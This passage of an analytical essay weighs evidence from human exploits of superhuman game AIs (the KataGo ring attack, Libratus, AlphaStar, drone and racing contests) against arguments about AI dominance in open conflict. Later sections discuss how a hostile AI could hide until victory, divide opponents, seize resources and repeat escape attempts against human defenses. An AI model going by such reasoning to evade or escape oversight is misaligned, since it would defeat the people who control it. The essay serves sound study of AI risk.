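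In Go, Timbers and colleagues found an exploit at every search setting they tried. Wang and colleagues put the exploit's win rate at 90% without search and 65% at 800 visits, against a program whose strength was between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman. The exploit worked much like the passing attack on KataGo. In one position, search lowered the program's estimated value of passing from a certain win to 0.23, but the program had already examined passing so often that it passed anyway.

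The method's failure against all but an early version of a chess program is poor evidence that chess is safer than Go, because the chess program was weak. Even with search, it could beat only the fifth of Stockfish's adjustable levels and lost to stronger ones, so there were winning strategies that the attacker hadn't found.

In a more recent paper, *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) compared methods for training small game-playing programs that don't use search. Each program trained for 1,000 rounds, or 10,000 in Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board. Savcı then froze the program and trained a new attacker against it for 400 rounds.

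Against programs trained by plain self-play, the attackers won 79% of games at Connect Four, 94% at Othello and 93% at Hex, but only 25% at Animal Shogi, a small Japanese relative of chess. Two methods, DeepNash's and Savcı's, pull a program towards a moving record of its own past play. Both cut the attackers' win rate at Connect Four to about 44%. At Othello, DeepNash's method cut it to 67% and Savcı's to 55%.

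Those methods made Animal Shogi programs easier to exploit. Savcı attributes this to plain self-play cycling between strategies at Connect Four and Othello but improving steadily at Animal Shogi, where the attackers' win rate fell from 52% to 28% during training. If so, how training progresses would be a better predictor than the rules of the game. Connect Four has no hidden information and is small enough to solve exactly, but plain self-play still produced a program that was easy to exploit. Hex seems to have been too hard for any of these small programs, so its result is weak evidence about strong ones.

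Researchers can also search for situations that a program handles badly, rather than for opponents that beat it. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, did this with a frozen program that plays video-game football. The method divides the pitch into 160 areas by the position of the ball, changes the starting situation and keeps those in which another program would do much better. It found such situations, including some involving offside, but an opponent would still have to bring them about in a match.

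### Dogfights, drones and racing cars

Three kinds of contest not listed in the table can test these predictors. All involve fast machines and short events, so if the pattern holds, the machine should often win at first, and a prepared human should have the best chance against a program that doesn't change.

In August 2020 the US defense research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs flying simulated F-16s with guns only. The winning program, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. It received exact data on the other aircraft's position, and it fired accurately in head-on passes that safety rules forbid in human training. The pilot changed tactics for the last fight and survived longer, which suggests he was learning, but he had only five fights in one session. Five straight wins are also compatible with a true win rate as low as 55%.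 DARPA and the Air Force flew an AI-controlled F-16 against a crewed one in 2023 but didn't say who won.

People had more time to prepare in drone racing. In results published in 2023, Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. The pilots had practised on the course for a week, but they mostly learned the course rather than how to beat Swift. A 60% win rate is a lead of only about 70 rating points, and with so few races the true rate could be anywhere from 39% to 79%. A race also offers less to exploit than Go, because each side is mainly trying to finish quickly. Swift lost mostly by colliding with gates or the other drone.

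In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former league champions in a knockout event in Abu Dhabi. Its single forward-facing camera gave it a view closer to a human pilot's. But a losing pilot has little chance to try something else in a knockout, so this event is even weaker evidence about adaptation.

In July 2021, Sony's Gran Turismo Sophy, a program for the racing game Gran Turismo, set faster laps than top drivers when racing alone, but a team of four Sophys lost 86–70 to four humans. Racing alone tests little besides speed and precision, while in traffic drivers can also block and outmaneuver one another. Sony's developers changed the network and its training, and Sophy's team won the October rematch 104–52. The drivers had more than three months between the matches, but they faced a modified program in October. Sony later put versions of Sophy in the commercial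 game, designed to be enjoyable opponents for ordinary players, so their results aren't a continuation of the match.

These contests fit the prediction about early wins, and Sophy's also fits the one about updates. None gave top humans months of play against an unchanged AI, so they don't test whether the lead would have lasted.

### What the cases can't separate

Nine programs are too few to separate the effects of eight features, particularly when the features tend to occur together. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are the only programs in the table that lack both search and a close approximation to equilibrium, and they also played the only real-time games. We can't tell whether search would have stopped the raids and split-pushing that beat them. Libratus had an approximate equilibrium strategy, search and overnight repairs, and nobody tested it with any of these removed.

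The contrast between chess and Go is the hardest to interpret. Draws, shorter traps and years of public testing could all make chess engines safer. But the successful Go attack used the equivalent of more than 2,000 days of computing on one graphics processor, and no comparable attempt on a top chess engine appears to be public. It is also hard to separate the effect of the game from that of the training method. Ring attacks have worked on KataGo, Leela Zero, Golaxy and several other strong Go programs, and Tseng and colleagues think the shared weakness could come from AlphaZero-style training or from deep learning more generally.

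The two best-supported predictors are measured closeness to equilibrium, which makes a program safe, and opponents' long access to a frozen copy, which makes them much more likely to find any weakness it has. The missing experiment for chess is fairly clear. It would train attackers against Stockfish and against Leela Chess Zero, which learned by self-play like KataGo, starting with weak versions and using as much computing as the Go researchers did. If the attackers beat only Leela, the training method would be the likelier cause. If they beat neither program, draws and the shorter traps of chess would look more important.

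## What the game record implies for open-ended conflict

People have beaten superhuman programs on even terms mainly when the program stayed the same while they studied it. That could be a reason to doubt that a much more intelligent AI would dominate people in war, politics or business, where its opponents would study it too. But people have studied chess engines for decades and still can't beat them, which suggests that such an AI would dominate. Either conclusion depends on how closely a game resembles a conflict with no agreed rules.

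### The capped-edge argument

The case for a limited advantage, which we can call the capped-edge argument, has four steps:

1. Conflict is adversarial. What helps one side hurts the other, so the losing side has a strong reason to respond.
2. Opponents study what beats them.
3. What they learn weakens the advantage that beat them, so each advantage decays.
4. Greater intelligence therefore gives only a limited lead.

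The computer scientists Barak and Edelman reach a similar conclusion by another route in their widely discussed essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They argue that the world is too unpredictable for very deep plans to pay off. In their view, intelligence helps most with work that people can judge as soon as it is finished, such as a piece of software, and less with decisions whose results take years to appear. They write that "An AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI CEO." They also expect people to have AI tools of their own, and they consider a contest between a company run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

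Swedish army test scores suggest that reasoning ability is not what sets top executives apart from other capable people. Men who became chief executives of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and men who became doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. These scores don't show how much an ability far outside the human range would help.

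AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives a mathematical reason why prediction runs out. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, which is why weather simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days. If errors double every τ days, a forecast stays useful for

T = τ · log2(Δ/δ)

days, where δ is the error in the first measurement and Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Suppose errors double every two days. Measuring a thousand times more accurately then adds only about 20 days, because 1,000 is roughly ten doublings.

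In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that machines far outplay people at chess, which they attribute mainly to speed, but they think few real tasks are similar. Narayanan writes in his World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, that "most tasks aren't like chess." The two expect chance to cause most of the remaining error in forecasting elections and in persuading people to act against their own interests, so they think trained people are already close to the best possible performance. Their essay excludes military AI, so it doesn't cover war.

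In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from later that year, the AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at human level. Someone writing in 1980 might have put the limit of forecasting at the accuracy of professional pundits, and someone writing in 2010 at that of the best individual forecasters. Better methods have since surpassed both, though this doesn't show how much room for improvement remains. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) adds an example from science. Human accuracy at predicting the structure of proteins had stalled at about 40% until DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%, and slowness was not what had held people back.

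Poker is a better test of whether unpredictability protects the weaker side. When Libratus played four specialists, the effect of luck on a single hand was about 90 times as large as the program's average edge per hand, but Libratus still won over 120,000 hands. It never planned beyond the hand it was playing. An AI with a small edge in each of thousands of decisions could similarly win a long conflict without planning far ahead, as long as no single piece of bad luck ended the conflict first.

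Barak and Edelman classify winning a chess game as a short-term goal, and they expect AI to excel at such goals. AI's success at games therefore doesn't count against their argument, which makes the argument harder to test with games.

### Chess as a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, wrote in TIME in March 2023 that humanity would probably suffer a total loss against a hostile superhuman intelligence. One of his comparisons was "a 10-year-old trying to play chess against Stockfish 15".

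He and Nate Soares develop this idea in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that predicting Stockfish's moves would require playing as well as Stockfish, but anyone can predict that it will beat them. They likewise expect that as AI gets smarter, its actions in the real world will become harder to predict, but it will become easier to predict that the AI will get what it wants.

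This reasoning is sound for an opponent who has not prepared a special attack, but KataGo's losses to the ring adversary show that the reasoning can fail for one who has. Yudkowsky had met a milder form of this problem before. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discussed how AlphaGo's games could look evenly matched to human players although AlphaGo won in the end. He wrote it after AlphaGo's second win over Lee Sedol, then added a note that the way AlphaGo lost game four had at least partly invalidated the essay.

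However, a flaw doesn't always end the machine's dominance. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives a fortress as an example of a position that people judge better than the engine does, but still rates Stockfish a 100-to-1 favorite against Magnus Carlsen at his peak.

### Do advantages decay?

Step 1 of the capped-edge argument is true of two-player games by design, but only partly true of real conflict. A chess player can't offer the other side a deal, recruit allies or threaten to make both players worse off. These options could help people limit their losses, but they could also help an AI, which might divide its opponents by making separate deals with some of them.

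Step 2 mostly holds. Libratus's opponents compared notes every evening, and Dota players shared OpenAI Five's weaknesses online within hours. But players have to know they are facing the machine, and most of AlphaStar's opponents on the public ladder did not. Players can also miss a weakness despite long study, as they did during three years of heavy KataGo use before 2022.

The problem is mainly in step 3. Studying a machine helps people exploit its errors and prepare for its surprises. Kasparov could learn that Fritz mishandled blocked positions, and Shin Jin-seo could memorize an opening. Study helps much less against strengths that don't depend on surprise. A player who knows exactly how Stockfish searches still can't calculate as far, and someone with a complete copy of Cepheus's poker strategy could win almost nothing from it. In chess, the machines' errors disappeared faster than people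 could find new ones, so even after twenty more years of study, people have not drawn matches again as they did in 2002 and 2003.

Step 4 would not follow even if step 3 were right, because a limited lead can still be decisive. If people could halve the best chess engines' lead of about 720 rating points, their expected score would still be only 11%, and they would lose nearly every match. The lead also has to shrink before the conflict is decided, so an advantage that disappears after five years doesn't help the weaker side if it has already lost by then.

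The game record suggests that preparation can remove much of a machine's advantage, or even reverse it, when the machine makes errors that opponents can find and repeatedly exploit, and the machine doesn't change.

### What people could do outside a game

In a real conflict, people could try to change the conditions instead of winning under them. Game organizers do this routinely, as DeepMind did when it tightened AlphaStar's speed limits. People facing a hostile AI might cut its electricity or network connections. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, points out that an AI caught early would depend on people for its power and servers and would face the world's armies.

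But a contest without rules also gives the machine more options than KataGo had in Go, where it could respond to an attack only by playing a better move. Even titotal says that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favor the more intelligent side.

People would also have AI on their side, and this is central to both of the essays that predict a limited lead. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is in any useful sense "more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI". *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is nearly true by definition, since every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor allow that their worldview might be called almost tautological, but reply that it still contradicts that of people who expect superintelligence.

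*AI is Not Normal Technology* uses chess history to argue against *AI as Normal Technology*. David Levy, who had won a bet that no computer would beat him by 1978, predicted that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue 6–0 in 1996 and said he would stake his life on it. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov argued for about two decades that a person with a computer would beat a computer alone. According to the essay, the human partner became useless around 2013.

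That history covers only one way of using AI, in which a person reviews the computer's suggestions and picks a move. In Go, people used AI to search for weaknesses, and Kellin Pelrine learned the ring attack from a program that plays ordinary Go far worse than KataGo. This is the best support in the record for Barak and Edelman's view that people with narrower AI tools could compete with a stronger AI. They note that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, and Pelrine did not have to repeat the program's million training games.

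Narayanan and Kapoor expect such searches to help defenders especially. A company can use AI to look for weaknesses in its own software and fix them before an attacker finds them. The KataGo experiments are less encouraging. KataGo's developers could repair every attack they knew about, but an attacker who trained against the finished program kept finding another. People defending a fixed system against an AI that could study it would be in the position of KataGo's developers, not the team that beat it.

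The AI Futures Project thinks that ordinary security would work against AI close to human ability and could provide valuable time, but doubts that it would hold against a far more capable opponent. It compares this to a person using good passwords and avoiding suspicious links, which is enough to stop most criminals but not a determined intelligence agency.

### What a hostile AI could deny its opponents

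The people who found exploits usually had a fixed target and plenty of practice. A hostile AI would not have to give its opponents either. It could change its methods after every setback, much as Libratus's overnight repairs removed the weaknesses that professionals had found.

An AI could also keep opponents from practising on a copy, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo, which professionals never found a reliable way to beat. Its developers would at least start with a copy, and Narayanan and Kapoor list the ability to examine a system from the inside as one of the defender's advantages. The developers could run the copy millions of times and train adversaries against it, as researchers did with KataGo. How long this advantage lasted would depend on how much the AI changed afterwards. An adversary that beat one version of KataGo did badly against a much earlier one, so what people learned from an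 old copy might not work against the current AI.

A reader of titotal's post makes a stronger objection, that a superintelligence would not let people discover there was a fight until it had guaranteed victory. Some players recognized AlphaStar on the ladder despite DeepMind's precautions, which is slight evidence about concealment. But AlphaStar had not learned to hide, and those players were looking for it. An AI that tried to avoid notice would probably do better, but it couldn't predict which habit would give it away.

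The real world also can't be reset after a failed attempt. Barak and Edelman see this as an obstacle for AI, because self-play works by trying a move, observing the result and starting over. If each step of a plan has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a random attempt gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time, and through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. A system that learns by trial and error would then almost never reach a success to learn from.

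AI systems usually train before a conflict, and much of that training can use simulations or records of what people have done, as AlphaStar's did. During the conflict itself, being unable to start over may hurt people more than AI, since people have depended on repeated games to find out what works. Lee Sedol lost his first three games against AlphaGo before he won one, so he would have lost a conflict with a single round.

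### A hundred tries

How much difference repetition makes is easy to calculate. During OpenAI's open weekend, people won 42 of 7,257 games of Dota 2, or 0.58%. If each try has that chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − 42/7,257)^n

For a hundred tries, this comes to about 44%. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

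| Conditions | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 independent tries | 44% |
| 10 independent tries | 6% |
| One try | 0.6% |
| 100 tries that all succeed or fail together | 0.6% |
| Up to 100 tries, with a 1% risk that each failure is the last | 29% |
| Up to 100 tries, with a 5% risk that each failure is the last | 10% |

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose one team in a hundred can win 58% of its games and the others can't win at all. The average win rate is still 0.58%, and a hundred randomly chosen teams playing one game each still have about a 44% chance of at least one win. But one randomly chosen team playing a hundred games has only about a 1% chance, because it is probably one of the teams that can't win. The open weekend looked somewhat like this, with fewer than one team in a hundred winning at all and one team winning ten games. In a real conflict, attempts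 would tend to fail together if people all relied on the same AI tools or shared the same mistaken idea of how the AI worked.

Human opponents who learn from each failure are more likely to win eventually. If their chance of success starts at 0.58% and grows by a tenth of its value after each failure, they have about a 28% chance of at least one success in twenty tries, compared with 11% if they don't improve. The team with ten wins probably benefited from such learning. If the machine also learns from each try, its improvement can cancel or reverse this effect.

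Even a small risk of final defeat limits how many tries people get. If each failure had a 5% chance of being the last, they would get only about twenty tries on average, even if they had planned for many more. If the first serious defeat is expected to be final, the row for one try applies, and adaptation has almost no role. Preparation before the conflict would still matter, but people would have to do it without feedback from the opponent.

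The same arithmetic can favor the AI. If people have to stop every attempt by an AI to escape their control, and each defense works 99.42% of the time, the AI has a 44% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Much therefore depends on which side needs only one success. In Dota, a win ended one game, and the next began with both sides even. In a real conflict, one human success might shut the AI down permanently or only delay it.

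The 0.58% is an average over mostly amateur teams in a restricted version of one game, so it is not an estimate of humanity's chances against any opponent. A professional team would have started with better odds. But against a more capable opponent, the chance of winning could be so small that even thousands of tries would hardly help.

### How much skill extra resources can offset

People might begin a conflict with far more money, computers and weapons than the AI, and in games a head start like this can make up for an enormous difference in skill. Robert Miles, who explains AI risk to the public, has compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. titotal takes him to mean that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

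titotal tested this against Stockfish 14. By rating alone, titotal, at about 1,100, should have won about one game in 1.3 million. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how much of the 2,450-point rating gap the missing pieces made up for, with figures above 2,450 meaning that titotal became the favorite.

| Stockfish played without | Value in pawns | titotal's results | Rating points offset |
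|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 5 | One win and one draw in about 50 games | About 1,800 |
| Two bishops | 6 | Two wins, two losses | About 2,400 |
| Its queen | 9 | Nine wins, one loss | About 2,800 |

The sample is small, and nobody has checked the Elo formula across gaps this large. But the queen games show that the more skilled player can lose from some starting positions. titotal won them by avoiding big mistakes and trading pieces at every opportunity.

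The rook games are more surprising because a rook is usually counted as worth only one pawn less than two bishops, yet an extra rook gave titotal far worse results. titotal thinks this is because a rook starts in the corner and usually becomes useful late in the game, so Stockfish effectively played the opening on level terms and won back material before the extra rook could help. Resources that people can't use early enough may count for little in other conflicts too. A country with large factories but few finished weapons could lose before its production mattered.

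The weaker side also needs some skill to benefit from a material advantage. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who thinks an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level, about 600 to a player rated 1,800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will probably lose a piece by accident anyway. As a child, titotal lost many games to a father who played without his queen.

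The stronger side's skill at playing from behind matters just as much. titotal would probably lose most fast games against the version of Leela trained to play without a queen. So the value of an extra queen against a much stronger player fell sharply within a few years, even though neither the rules nor human ability changed. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* mentions that Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura in November 2020 after starting two pawns down, which is another sign that a modest head start may not be enough.

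The advantage humans need to beat a superhuman AI varies by game. Shin beat KataGo in 2026 with two extra stones and far more time, but nobody can say how many chess pieces or soldiers would give an equivalent advantage. In some contests, adding more people may not help at all. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* imagines all the world's grandmasters working together to choose one move a day against AlphaZero. The writer would bet their life savings on AlphaZero, though nobody has run the experiment.

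titotal is careful about how far the chess result extends. People would need much more than a 30% advantage in numbers, the share by which titotal's material exceeded Stockfish's in the queen games, because human generals have often won while heavily outnumbered by opponents no less intelligent than themselves. Nobody has measured what would count as a queen in war or politics, where both sides would also disagree about which resources matter.

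Resources also change hands more easily outside chess. A captured chess piece leaves the board, whereas an AI could earn money, take over computers or persuade people to work for it. Anything it took from its human opponents would narrow their lead twice, by adding to its resources and reducing theirs. The size of that lead therefore depends on when people notice the AI. While it still runs on a few servers they control, it may be at a far greater disadvantage than a chess engine playing without its queen, but years later it may have already acquired much of what it lacked.
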